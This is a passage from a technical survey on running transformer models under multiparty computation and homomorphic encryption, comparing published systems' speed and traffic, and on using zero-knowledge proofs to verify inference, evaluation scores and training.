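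## Running a transformer under multiparty computation

A transformer layer combines all the operations of the previous section, and most of its traffic comes from the non-linear ones. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reports the time, traffic and rounds for each kind of step in RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter relative of BERT that sorts texts into categories. The table gives its figures for running a 128-token text through SHAFT, a 2025 system in which two semi-honest servers compute on shares and a trusted dealer supplies the triples. The local network carries 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and the global network carries 100 megabits per second with a delay of 80 milliseconds.

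| Step | Time, local network | Time, global network | Traffic | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 10.8 s | 100 s | 1.52 GB | 98 |
| Softmax | 17.0 s | 266 s | 4.28 GB | 492 |
| GELU | 17.4 s | 234 s | 4.18 GB | 228 |
| LayerNorm | 2.7 s | 110 s | 0.11 GB | 650 |
| Whole model | 51.2 s | 736 s | 10.46 GB | 1,495 |

Matrix products, which dominate a transformer's ordinary arithmetic, account for only 15% of the traffic here.

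### One layer, step by step

RoBERTa has 12 layers, and each one starts with shares of a 128 × 768 matrix of activations. The servers use matrix triples to multiply the activations by the weights, which gives the queries, keys and values, and then multiply the queries by the keys. The matrix products in each layer take about eight rounds in total.

Each of the layer's 12 attention heads now has 128 × 128 scores, or 196,608 in total. Softmax takes about 1.8 kB of traffic per score. Most protocols begin by finding the largest score in each row with a knockout tournament, which takes seven stages of comparisons for 128 scores. They then subtract this score from the others and compute the exponentials. BumbleBee, a system for a client and a server, approximates e^x as (1 + x/64)^64, which takes six squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.365, while the exact value is 0.368.

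To divide by the sum of the exponentials, d, the parties start from a guess y for 1/d and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − dy). For d = 1.3, a guess of 0.8 becomes 0.768 and then 0.76923, correct to five digits. Each squaring or replacement needs the previous result, so the rounds add up. SHAFT avoids both the tournament and the division by using a different iterative method, but its softmax still takes 41 rounds per layer.

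GELU acts on 128 × 3,072 numbers per layer and sends almost 900 bytes for each. LayerNorm sends little data because it needs only 256 inverse square roots per layer. But it computes them by a long chain of multiplications, so it needs 54 rounds of communication per layer, more than any other step. As a result, LayerNorm takes 40 times longer on the global network than on the local one.

These iterations work only if the first guess is fairly close, which is hard to ensure when nobody can see the numbers. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) reports that the inputs to normalization in Llama2-7B range from about 10^−5 to 10^3. The inverse square root in CrypTen, the library SHAFT is built on, overflows for inputs above about 330. Capano and colleagues point out that such errors are hard to detect because no server sees the intermediate values.

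A classifier like RoBERTa outputs a few scores, which go to the client. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 32,000 or more. The parties can find the highest score with another tournament, which takes 15 stages and 31,999 comparisons for 32,000 tokens. Alternatively, they can send all the scores to the client, who picks a token. This requires much less traffic but gives the client 32,000 numbers that depend on the secret weights.

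The chosen token then has to go back into the model without the servers learning it. The client can secret-share a list that has a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. The servers multiply this list by the embedding table, in which each row is the list of numbers that represents one token, and get shares of the chosen token's row.

### Simpler formulas for the non-linear steps

MPCFormer, published in 2023, replaced GELU with the polynomial 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which takes one multiplication of shared numbers and no comparisons. The polynomial is a poor approximation. At x = 0 it equals 0.5, while GELU equals 0. The model's owner therefore has to retrain the altered network to imitate the original. When Capano and colleagues replaced softmax with a quadratic function in their own fine-tuning, accuracy fell to nearly that of random guessing. Zhao and Fang put the reported loss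 of quality for MPCFormer and a similar system at 1–2%, and object that retraining produces a new model whose quality someone has to establish again.

Closer approximations work with the existing weights. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approximates GELU as 0 below −5, x above 3, and four quadratic polynomials in between. From −1 to 1, the polynomial is roughly 0.348x² + 0.5x + 0.005. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.342, compared with 0.346 for GELU. The largest error anywhere is about 0.012.

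The parties must not learn which piece applies, since that would reveal the approximate size of x. Earlier protocols evaluate every polynomial and then select one of the results in secret. Shen and colleagues select the three coefficients first and evaluate a single polynomial. In their largest model, this cut GELU's traffic by 81% compared with BumbleBee.

Zhao and Fang instead narrow the range of the inputs to normalization. They noticed that extremely large activations occur mainly where certain tokens, such as a period or a line break, first appear in a text. Their system, SOAL, puts these tokens before every prompt so that the extreme values occur there rather than in the user's text. The model's owner can compute the keys and values for this prefix in advance. Normalizing the remaining inputs then takes two iterations, compared with 11 in CrypTen.

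The prefix also helps with softmax, where the parties can subtract a number near the maximum instead of the maximum itself. SOAL subtracts the largest of four scores at fixed positions, which is the exact maximum more than 90% of the time.

With a 512-token prompt, SOAL cut the time Llama2-7B took to generate one token from 429 to 194 seconds, and the traffic from 702 to 261 GB. The time for softmax fell from 200 to 27 seconds. Perplexity rose only from 5.55 to 5.58, without retraining. The two parties each had an A100 chip and were connected at 10 gigabytes per second. At one gigabit per second, sending the 261 GB would take at least 17 minutes, even if it were split evenly between the two directions.

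### Encrypting the linear layers

Systems that mix homomorphic encryption with shares switch from encrypted numbers to shares before each non-linear step and back afterward. A layer needs four conversions in each direction, one for softmax, one for GELU and two for normalization.

Encryption reduces communication but adds computation. BOLT, a 2024 system of this kind, spends 64 of its 91 seconds on linear layers on Capano and colleagues' local network, although these layers account for only 2.75 of its 25.7 GB of communication. On the global network, the linear layers take 89 of 1,744 seconds.

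*EncFormer* reduces the traffic of the conversions. Its encryption scheme works on complex numbers, and it stores a second number in the imaginary part, which earlier systems left unused. This halves the number of encrypted messages sent. Running BERT-base (110 million parameters) on 128 tokens takes 2.1 minutes on a one-gigabit local network and 8.9 minutes at 100 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond round trip. The parties exchange 2.2 GB in the non-linear steps, plus about a tenth of that in the conversions. The computing times were measured on an A100, but the network times were calculated from the number of bytes and rounds.

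If the server running a mixture-of-experts model multiplies by only the chosen expert's weights, it learns which expert was chosen, which reveals something about the client's text. Running every expert would hide the choice but waste most of the computation. In SecMoE, the parties compute an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen expert and zeros for the others. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives it the chosen expert's weights in encrypted form. It then multiplies these by the encrypted activations. This is slower than multiplying by unencrypted weights, but the server does it for only one expert.

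Shen and colleagues tested SecMoE on Switch-Base, a Google model with 7 billion parameters when each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts. For an eight-token input over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, SecMoE took 12.1 minutes and exchanged 2.9 GB of data. BumbleBee, which ran every expert, took 32.3 minutes and exchanged 19.1 GB.

### Function secret sharing on graphics chips

With function secret sharing, graphics chips can evaluate many of the dealer's keys at once. SIGMA, published in 2024, used this method to run a 13-billion-parameter model in 38 seconds. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) lists 19 GB of traffic and 419 GB of keys for that run. The 38 seconds do not include producing or delivering the keys, which must be new for every run.

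Zhao and Fang measured the trade-off on one set of machines. For GPT-2 and a 512-token prompt, SOAL with ordinary shares took 23.3 seconds and 24.6 GB. Built on SIGMA's protocols, it took 7.6 seconds and 4.6 GB, plus 61.8 GB of keys. Without SOAL's changes, SIGMA's keys grew from 6.8 GB for 64 tokens to 256 GB for 1,024, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt length.

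Designers have usually written a separate protocol for each non-linear function. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaces these protocols with a compiler. The designer describes a function as a list of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. The compiler then produces two operations on the masked input. The first is a combined comparison that returns every yes-or-no answer the function needs, and the second looks up the coefficients for the right interval. On BERT- and GPT-style models, FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type, with 9–16% less traffic and keys 20–24% smaller. It relies on two servers that do not collude.

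### Generating text

Classifying a text takes one pass through the model, but writing a reply takes one pass per token. If a model as deep as RoBERTa wrote 100 tokens with SHAFT's protocols, the servers would need about 150,000 rounds of communication. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per round, they would spend about 100 minutes waiting for messages.

The parties can cache shares of earlier tokens' keys and values to avoid recomputing them. But each new token has to be compared with every token in the cache, so the work per token keeps growing. Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every cached token adds 1,024 attention scores to each later step. Zhao and Fang's figures come to about 1.4 kB of softmax traffic per score for CrypTen and 120 bytes for SOAL. With 1,000 tokens in the cache, softmax alone would require about 1.4 GB of traffic per new token with CrypTen and 0.12 GB with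 SOAL.

MPCache, a 2025 system, removes less useful entries from the cache. This is easy in an ordinary program, but under MPC the usefulness of each entry is secret, so the parties have to rank the entries without seeing them.

Homomorphic encryption is also inefficient when it processes few tokens at once, because much of each encrypted message goes unused. Each encrypted message in EncFormer can hold 32,768 numbers. The activations of 128 tokens in BERT-base fill exactly three messages, while a single token's 768 activations still need one and leave it 98% empty. NEXUS, a 2025 system that uses only homomorphic encryption, avoids this waste by serving 32 requests together. Das and colleagues list its time as 52 seconds per token in such a batch, but estimate about 28 minutes for a single request.

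Speculative decoding could reduce the number of passes. A small public model drafts several tokens, and the secret model checks all of them in one pass. The reduction depends on how often the two models agree.

### Results since 2023

PUMA was the first of these systems to run a model with 7 billion parameters. In 2023 it generated text with LLaMA-7B using three servers on a 20-gigabit local network, and the second token took 164 seconds and required 2.1 GB of communication. BumbleBee later used two servers instead of three but took 832 seconds per token. The next table compares these results with newer ones, all from systems that assume semi-honest parties.

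| System | Model and input | Parties | Network | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | LLaMA-7B, second token of a reply | Three servers | 20 Gbit/s | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA, 2024 | 13 billion parameters, one pass | Two parties and a dealer | Local | 38 s, without keys | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |
| SHAFT, 2025 | RoBERTa, 125 million, 128 tokens | Two servers and a dealer | 3 Gbit/s; 100 Mbit/s | 51 s; 736 s | 10.5 GB |
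| SPRINT, 2026 | The same, with public base weights | Two servers and a dealer | 3 Gbit/s; 100 Mbit/s | 33 s; 613 s | 6.6 GB |
| EncFormer, 2026 | BERT-base, 110 million, 128 tokens | Client and server | 1 Gbit/s; 100 Mbit/s | 126 s; 534 s | 2.2 GB, without conversions |
| SecMoE, 2026 | Switch-Base, 7 billion, 8 tokens | Client and server | 1 Gbit/s; 400 Mbit/s | 726 s; 884 s | 2.9 GB |
| SOAL, 2026 | Llama2-7B, 512 tokens | Client, server and dealer | 10 gigabytes/s | 194 s | 261 GB |
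| SOAL, 2026 | Mixtral 8x7B, 512 tokens | Client, server and dealer | 10 gigabytes/s | 668 s | 985 GB |

The rows do not form a ranking. On a local network, SHAFT looks faster than EncFormer, but its dealer prepares the triples beforehand. Shen and colleagues left SHAFT out of their tests for this reason. Figures for the same system can also differ. For BOLT running a BERT-size model on a local network, *EncFormer* lists 15.5 minutes and 63.6 GB, while Capano and colleagues list 91 seconds and 25.7 GB. Part of the difference probably comes from a BOLT option that drops unimportant words from the text and cuts traffic by a factor of 2.3.

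Das and colleagues collected 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026 and checked which of the 1,891 possible pairs had comparable results. Two results counted as comparable only if they agreed on eight points, including what the system hides, whom the parties trust, the type of model, how closely the protocol follows the original model, and which resource use was counted. In 395 pairs, the systems ran the same type of workload. Of these, 277 also matched in how faithfully they ran the model, and 58 of those passed the checks on privacy, trust and resource use. Only one pair agreed on all eight points, because the developers of one system had reimplemented the other. When Das and colleagues counted missing information as a match, the number rose to 93.

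They also looked for the causes of each reported speedup. Better cryptography contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside some other change, such as a simpler model, larger batches or faster hardware.

Comparisons are therefore most reliable when one team ran both systems on its own machines, as with SOAL against CrypTen or SecMoE against BumbleBee. These usually show an improvement by a factor of two or three. SPRINT's lead over SHAFT is less clear because SPRINT does not hide the base model.

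Only four of the 62 systems protect against malicious parties, while 55 assume semi-honest ones. One of the four is Mosformer, a three-server system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025). They report that, once preparation is complete, it runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems.

According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and the 2024 model was still the largest in July 2026. They list CryptoMoE separately because its model has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token.

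Their count does not include Zhao and Fang's run of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model that has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token. The protection in that run may be weaker, however. In the CrypTen version, the activation function caused 2.60 times as much traffic as in Llama2-7B, exactly the ratio expected if the parties ran only the two chosen experts for each token. Unless the parties also hid the choice, as SecMoE does, they learned which experts the text activated.

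### An estimate for 70 billion parameters

If time and traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, then based on PUMA's figures, a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly 27 minutes (ten times 164 seconds) and 21 GB of traffic for each token. A 500-token reply would take nine and a half days and about 10 TB.

Das and colleagues make the same projection and test how much it depends on the assumption of proportional growth. A token would take about 17 minutes if time grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, and about 43 minutes if the power were 1.2. The traffic could well be lower. Llama 2-70B has 2.5 times as many layers as the 7B version and activations twice as wide, so it has about five times as many activations per token, which would mean roughly 10 GB of traffic.

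Network delay adds more time when the servers are far apart. SHAFT needs about 125 rounds per layer, and Llama 2-70B has 80 layers, so a similar protocol would take about 10,000 rounds per token. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per round, the servers would wait almost seven minutes per token, however fast their chips were. Sending 21 GB over a single 100-megabit connection would take another 28 minutes.

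Function secret sharing is faster but doesn't reduce the amount of data that must be sent. Das and colleagues project that one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model using SIGMA's method would take 115 seconds and 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys. Delivering the keys over SIGMA's local network would take about 20 minutes. An unprotected model of this size produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so all these methods are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower.

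### Revealing part of the computation

Many companies adapt a public model to their own data and need to hide only the changes. SPRINT takes advantage of this with a small adapter. If X is the matrix of activations and W the public weights, a linear layer computes

XW + (XA)B,

where A and B are narrow matrices. Fine-tuning changes only B, so A can be public as well. The servers multiply their shares of X by W and A without exchanging messages, and only the product with B needs a triple. About 99% of the parameters stay public. Traffic for the linear layers falls from 1.43 GB to 0.02 GB, and their time on the local network from 10.4 to 2.3 seconds.

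Everyone then knows which base model the company uses, and a company that trained its own model from scratch gains nothing. The non-linear steps also limit the saving, because they still run on shares. SPRINT is 18.6 seconds faster than SHAFT, but only about eight of those seconds come from the linear layers. Most of the rest comes from a faster softmax, which would work with secret weights too.

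If the weights are entirely public, only the client's text needs protection. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for this case that lets a client outsource Llama 2-70B inference with 179 MB of local storage, whereas running the model locally would take 140 GB. Llama 2-70B has far more than 13 billion parameters, but this problem is easier than the hospital's because no company has weights to hide.

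Other designs reveal intermediate values. *Fission*, a 2025 design from the company Nillion, uses MPC for the linear layers and sends the inputs of the non-linear steps to a separate group of computers, which process them in the clear. The values are shuffled so that no computer can determine their original positions. According to Nillion's *Papers* list, Fission achieves up to eight times the speed and an eighth of the bandwidth of earlier work. *PermLLM* (2024) also combines random shuffling with cryptography and, according to its title, performs private inference within three seconds over a wide-area network.

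Shuffling hides the order of the values but not the values themselves. An observer who knows the model's weights and sees a shuffled list of activations for each token of a prompt can recover the prompt one token at a time. The observer runs the model on every possible first token, sorts each result, and looks for a match with the sorted version of the first list. The same method then finds the second token, and so on, because activations do not depend on later text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 100-token prompt takes at most 3.2 million trials, compared with up to 32,000^100 if the observer had to guess the whole prompt at once.

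Designers can add noise or split the data among more computers to make such attacks harder. But the ICML paper *Hidden No More* describes an attack on the user's prompt that still works against various defenses based on shuffling and noise. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovers a model's weights despite shuffling. Such a design's security therefore depends on which values each computer sees, and a general proof about secret sharing does not cover values that leave the protocol.

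The 70-billion-parameter result from a system called FLUTE has a similar limitation. FLUTE encrypts only part of the transformer, so Das and colleagues leave the result out of their record.

### Uses for small models

The estimate for 70 billion parameters matters little to someone who only needs a classifier. At SPRINT's speed on a local network, one pair of servers could classify about 2,600 short texts a day. SOAL used function secret sharing on two A100 chips to run GPT-2 on a 128-token prompt in 1.5 seconds, after the dealer had supplied 12 GB of keys. A hospital that screens reports overnight could accept such delays. Pentyala and colleagues' drug model is faster still, taking 10 milliseconds per prediction.

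A hospital could run a 125-million-parameter classifier on a laptop if the company handed it over, so MPC is worth the overhead for such a small model only when the company insists on keeping the weights secret, for instance because it trained them on other patients' records. A small classifier also cannot replace a large language model for tasks such as answering open-ended questions about a long medical history, where both the model's size and the length of the text slow MPC down.

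## Combining secrecy with proof of correctness

Neither method alone lets the hospital and the company keep their secrets and also prove that the prediction is correct. A single prover would have to see both the record and the weights, and most fast MPC protocols are semi-honest, meaning they assume that every party follows the rules. A party that breaks the rules can spoil the result and may also learn the other party's secrets. *SIMC* (2022), a paper on dishonest clients, cites an attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues in which a client deviates from a semi-honest protocol and extracts the server's whole model.

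### Catching cheaters during the computation

Protocols with malicious security let the honest parties detect a false message and stop. SPDZ does this with authentication tags, and *CompactTag* (2023) reports that computing the tags adds significant time, especially for large linear layers.

Cheng and colleagues measured the cost of protection directly by running Mosformer, their three-server system, with and without its checks. Mosformer tolerates one dishonest server. It uses a form of function secret sharing whose keys the servers can test for errors, and the servers run each comparison redundantly to expose a false result. These are the figures for a local network:

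| Model and input | Checks | Preparation | Run | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Off | 323 s | 20 s | 41.6 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | On | 548 s | 59 s | 72.0 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Off | 160 s | 9.7 s | 20.6 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | On | 274 s | 39 s | 36.7 GB |

Mosformer's checks make the run itself three to four times as long, but the total time less than doubles because most of it is preparation. With preparation included, GPT-2 takes 313 seconds on Mosformer, compared with 116 on the semi-honest system SHAFT in the same tests. However, SHAFT, unlike Mosformer, relies on a trusted dealer.

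Newer systems improve on earlier ones that protect against malicious participants. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks, with communication that grows in proportion to the number of parties instead of its square. For two parties, *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of 1.49 to 2.69 times over a 2025 system. Neither comparison shows how much overhead the protection adds.

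Even with these checks, an outsider must trust the servers about the result, because all of them together could fabricate a consistent record of a computation that never happened.

### One proof from shared secrets

*Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) introduced a way to convince outsiders as well. Several parties hold shares of the witness and run the prover's program as a multiparty computation (MPC), which produces an ordinary SNARK that anyone can check. Proving and MPC can each slow a computation by a factor of thousands, so naively combining them could slow it by a factor of millions. But much of a prover's work is addition and multiplication by public numbers, which each party can do on its own shares.

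Parties can, for example, compute a KZG commitment from their shares of the weights. On a toy curve where adding a point to itself 101 times gives zero, the commitment to a weight of 7 is 7P, where P is a published point. If two parties hold the shares 40 and 68, one computes 40P and the other 68P, which add up to 108P, or 7P. The parties can open the commitment in the same way, because opening only requires dividing a shared polynomial by a public one. They can also run Fourier transforms, which many provers use to convert polynomials from one form to another, without exchanging messages. The challenges come from hashing the proof's messages, which are public.

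Multiplying two secrets takes a multiplication triple and an exchange of messages. Plonk, a widely used proof system, needs the running products of a long list of secrets. Multiplying the entries in order would take one round per entry. Ozdemir and Boneh use an older trick that takes the same number of rounds for a list of any length, though longer lists need more random numbers. To multiply the secrets 6 and 9 modulo 101, the parties prepare shares of random numbers, such as r₀ = 2, r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 4. They reveal 6r₀/r₁ = 63 and 9r₁/r₂ = 87 at the same time. When they multiply these in public, r₁ cancels, leaving 27. Each party then multiplies its share of r₂/r₀ = 2 by 27, which gives the parties shares of 54.

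The sumcheck protocol for matrix products also works well on secret-shared data. Its random points are public, so each party can combine rows and halve the lists using only its own shares. Only computing the three coefficients of each round's polynomial requires multiplying two secrets. With three servers and replicated sharing, each server can add up its terms before sending anything, so it sends one number per coefficient regardless of the size of the matrices.

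Hashing secret data is much harder. Ozdemir and Boneh estimate that even hash functions designed for such settings take hundreds of multiplications. FlashProve and Sable, the fastest provers for language models, hash encoded secrets throughout the proof, so they are poorly suited to this method. Each party could instead build a hash tree over its own shares, but the proof and the verifier's work would grow in proportion to the number of parties.

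In tests over a 3-gigabit link, three provers took about as long as a single prover when using a protocol that requires most of them to be honest. Protocols that tolerate cheating by all but one party took about twice as long, because each party also computes on the tags. These ratios exclude the time spent preparing triples and apply to statements with more than about a thousand constraints, which are equations with one multiplication each. On slow connections, sending data takes most of the time.

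The largest statement that Ozdemir and Boneh tested had about a million constraints and did not involve a neural network. In Yunxiao Wang's design for DeepSeek-V3, a single large matrix product takes about 21 million constraints. No one appears to have published a collaborative proof for a language model of any size. The low overhead applies only to building the proof. The parties must first run the model under MPC to get shares of the whole witness, which adds the full running time and network traffic of MPC.

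Later work tries to distribute the proving more efficiently. *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a fully distributed prover that is secure against malicious participants. TACEO's reading list *Collaborative SNARKs* describes EOS, a system that uses the proof to detect errors, which reduces the overhead of protecting against cheating.

Even if all the provers collude, they cannot prove a false statement, since together they are no stronger than a single prover. But colluding provers can recover each other's secrets. A dishonest prover can also learn something from whether the proof succeeds. For instance, if the statement requires two secrets to have the same first bit, one prover can enter a secret that starts with 0 and learn the other secret's first bit from the result.

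### Hidden tokens that test the provider

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) shows how a user of private inference can check the result with little extra computation. Because the provider cannot read the prompt, it cannot tell which of the prompt's tokens are there as a test.

The user inserts three such tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The user also changes the attention mask, which sets which tokens each token can attend to, so that the sentinels and the prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party has already run the model on many sets of sentinels and published the scores. The user compares the returned scores with the published ones.

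In the tests, rounding changed the scores of an honest run by at most 10.9, summed over all the scores. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and using an 8-bit copy of the model changed them by at least 3,499.

Under MPC, sentinels alone give little protection, because the servers can see where each token's shares are and skip some tokens. With 128 prompt tokens and three sentinels, servers that skip one token avoid the sentinels 98% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore also mix one of 100 secret noise patterns into the prompt tokens. A small trained layer then predicts the pattern from the model's final output for each token. Servers that skip a token have to guess the pattern, and they have a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

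The method assumes that the model's weights are public, that a trusted party prepares the reference scores and the noise layers, and that the servers do not pool their shares. If the servers pooled their shares, they could find the sentinels and the noise.

Three sentinels lengthen a 128-token prompt by 2.3%. With SIGMA as the private method, generating one token with Llama-2-7B took 22.1 seconds on a local network, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Pal and colleagues report almost the same time, 22.2 seconds, over a 305-megabit-per-second wide-area connection. That connection can carry only about 0.85 GB in 22.2 seconds, and SIGMA exchanged 19 GB for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so the reported time probably excludes sending most of SIGMA's traffic.

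Proofs have also become much faster since zkLLM. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token of Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt. That is about seven times faster than the SIGMA result per token processed and active parameter, though on a newer chip. So sentinels and noise are no longer a faster substitute for a proof, though they add little computation for someone who already needs private inference.

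Their guarantee is also much weaker than a SNARK's. In tests on a model with only 1 billion parameters, the noise layer detected the pattern about 99% of the time. The user is supposed to reject a run if any token fails, so an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only 28% of the time if errors were independent, although errors within one prompt probably tend to occur together.

Deliberate tampering is a more serious problem. In the tested model, the final output for each token has 2,048 numbers, and the noise layer computes only 100 linear combinations of them. A server that knows this layer could change its share in a way that leaves all 100 results the same but makes the model choose a different next token. The 1% bound does not cover this attack because it applies only to servers that guess the noise.

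Merbaum and colleagues offer firmer guarantees for public weights. In their system, also called Maverick, the client computes the non-linear steps itself and sends only the products with weight matrices to a server. To hide an input x, the client sends x + x′, where x′ is a random-looking mask. Removing the mask from the server's answer would normally take as much work as computing the original product, so the client builds each mask from a few columns of a public matrix, whose products with the weights are available in advance. To check the answer, the client combines Freivalds' test with an error-correcting code, so a small random sample is enough, as in Sable's commitments.

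The private mode requires a round of messages for every multiplication, so it suits machines in the same data center. Without privacy, a laptop generated 7 to 15 checked tokens per second with Llama 4.

### Tying inputs to commitments

Neither malicious security nor a joint proof stops the company from entering a cheaper model's weights, or the hospital from entering an altered record. To prevent this, each party can publish a commitment to its input beforehand, and the parties can then prove that the output is correct for the committed inputs.

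Signatures can do the same for data from someone else. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) suggests that MPC servers could jointly prove that data providers signed the inputs and that the computation used those inputs and produced the stated output. If a laboratory signed its results, the hospital could not alter them before the computation.

Commitments can help others detect false data later, though they don't prevent a party from committing to it. In an example from Ozdemir and Boneh, hospitals commit to lists of the services they provided and then jointly prove a statistic about those services. Each patient can check that their hospital's list contains the right entry, and an investigator can later ask a hospital to open its commitment.

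Checking a commitment inside a proof can take more work than the computation itself. Ozdemir and Boneh count about 364 constraints per bank transaction in a hash tree, about 300 of them for hashing. Even with 31 one-byte weights packed into each field element, a 125-million-parameter model would need about 1.2 billion constraints for hashing alone, more than a thousand times as many as their largest test.

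*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) avoids this work with commitments that the proof system can use directly. The commitments are curve points, so the parties can build them from shares. A shared commitment can also link several smaller proofs, each involving only the parties whose data it needs. In one application, this approach was 18 to 55 times faster than Ozdemir and Boneh's construction and sent 0.2% as much data.

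### A secret test set and secret weights

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret multiple-choice questions and a developer has a model with secret weights. The evaluator does not want the questions to end up in training data, and the developer will not hand over the weights. Neither can be the sole prover, because neither may see the whole witness. They could combine the methods above as follows:

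1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and to the tables and scales of the integer model. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the questions and answers, with random numbers mixed in so that nobody can test guesses against it. They also agree on a scoring rule.
2. They secret-share their inputs among three servers.
3. The servers run the model on every question, compare its replies with the correct answers and count the matches, all on shares. They open only the total, say 812.
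4. The servers jointly prove that the committed model scores 812 on the committed questions under the agreed rule.

The developer cannot adjust the model to the questions, and the evaluator cannot replace questions after seeing the score, because both commitments come first.

| | Commits to | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, tables and scales | The score, and the number and maximum length of the questions | The questions and answers |
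| Evaluator | Questions and answers | The score and the model's architecture | The weights and individual replies |
| Anyone else | Nothing | The score, the architecture and the size of the test | All of the secrets above |

A score out of 1,000 reveals at most about ten bits of information, but repeated tests reveal more. If the evaluator swaps one question and the score falls by one point, the model must have answered the old question correctly and the new one incorrectly. The developer should therefore limit the number of tests.

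Judging by Mosformer's results, a model the size of BERT-base would need about seven days and 72 TB of traffic on a local network to answer 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each, before the servers begin the joint proof.

*PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data markets, reduces the proving work by sampling. The prover commits to the weights and inputs, then proves only some of the layers for some of the inputs. In each proof, either the weights or the input is public, so a single prover can build it.

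If the evaluator is willing to reveal the questions, the evaluator and the developer don't need MPC. The developer commits to the weights, the evaluator reveals the questions, and the developer publishes an ordinary proof of the score. The evaluator then needs new questions for the next test.

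## Proving claims about training and test results to auditors and other states

When a company publishes a test score for a model with secret weights, outsiders normally have to take its word for the result. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the score is correct while keeping the weights secret. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, Tobin South and colleagues set out a complete procedure:

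1. The developer turns the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of its weights.
2. It runs the model on a set of test questions.
3. For each question, it proves that a model with the published hash gives the stated answer.
4. It publishes the answers and the proofs. Anyone can check the proofs, mark the answers and work out the score.
5. Later, a customer who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

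Without the last step, the developer could test a strong model and then sell access to a weak one. Each challenge covers only one reply, but customers who challenge replies at random will eventually catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model.

If the developer publishes every answer, a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can avoid this through recursion, by publishing a single proof that the other proofs are all valid, that they refer to the same weights and that, say, 812 of the answers are correct. The public then learns only the score. However, auditors can no longer look for patterns in the answers. A face recognition system can have high overall accuracy but do much worse on women and people with darker skin, and a single score would not show the difference.

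South and colleagues used the ezkl toolkit to test their method on small models. The table gives the time for one proof and the size of the proving key, a file the prover needs for every proof.

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
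| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

For the simple network, proving the results of a 10,000-question test would take about 50 minutes. For nanoGPT, each proof covers one token, so proving a 100-token answer would take 77 hours on one machine. The developer could split the work across several machines by generating the whole answer first and then proving its tokens in parallel.

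### Scores for large models

Newer provers make the same procedure practical for much larger models. A test of 1,000 questions, with 1,000 tokens for each question and its answer, comes to a million tokens. At the speed Sable reached with four texts in one proof, proving all of Qwen2.5-32B's answers would take about 4.3 hours on one graphics chip, which would cost roughly $11 to rent. Sable does not hide the weights, so this works only for open-weight models.

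When the weights are secret, FlashProve suits multiple-choice tests because it checks one new token by default, which is enough for an answer of A, B, C or D. One H100 would take about 2.6 hours to generate proofs for 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, in batches of 24. The proofs would total 19 GB, and an auditor with 24 CPU cores could check them in about 15 minutes.

These are calculations from published speeds, and no one appears to have published such a proof of a large model's test score. Still, they show that proving overhead matters much less for a test than for a service. A 72-fold overhead is prohibitive for a service handling a trillion tokens a day, but a developer needs to prove a test result only once per model version.

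As in the earlier example of an evaluator with a secret test set, the developer should commit to the weights before seeing any questions. If the questions must stay secret, the two sides also need multiparty computation.

### Proving one training step

A test score does not show how the developer trained the model. Xia and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuning service that skips part of a customer's data or uses settings other than those it agreed to. To rule this out, the service has to prove that it carried out the training as promised.

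Training repeats three operations. The forward pass runs the model on some examples and measures its error, called the loss. The backward pass computes the gradients, which are the rates at which the loss would change with each weight. The update moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

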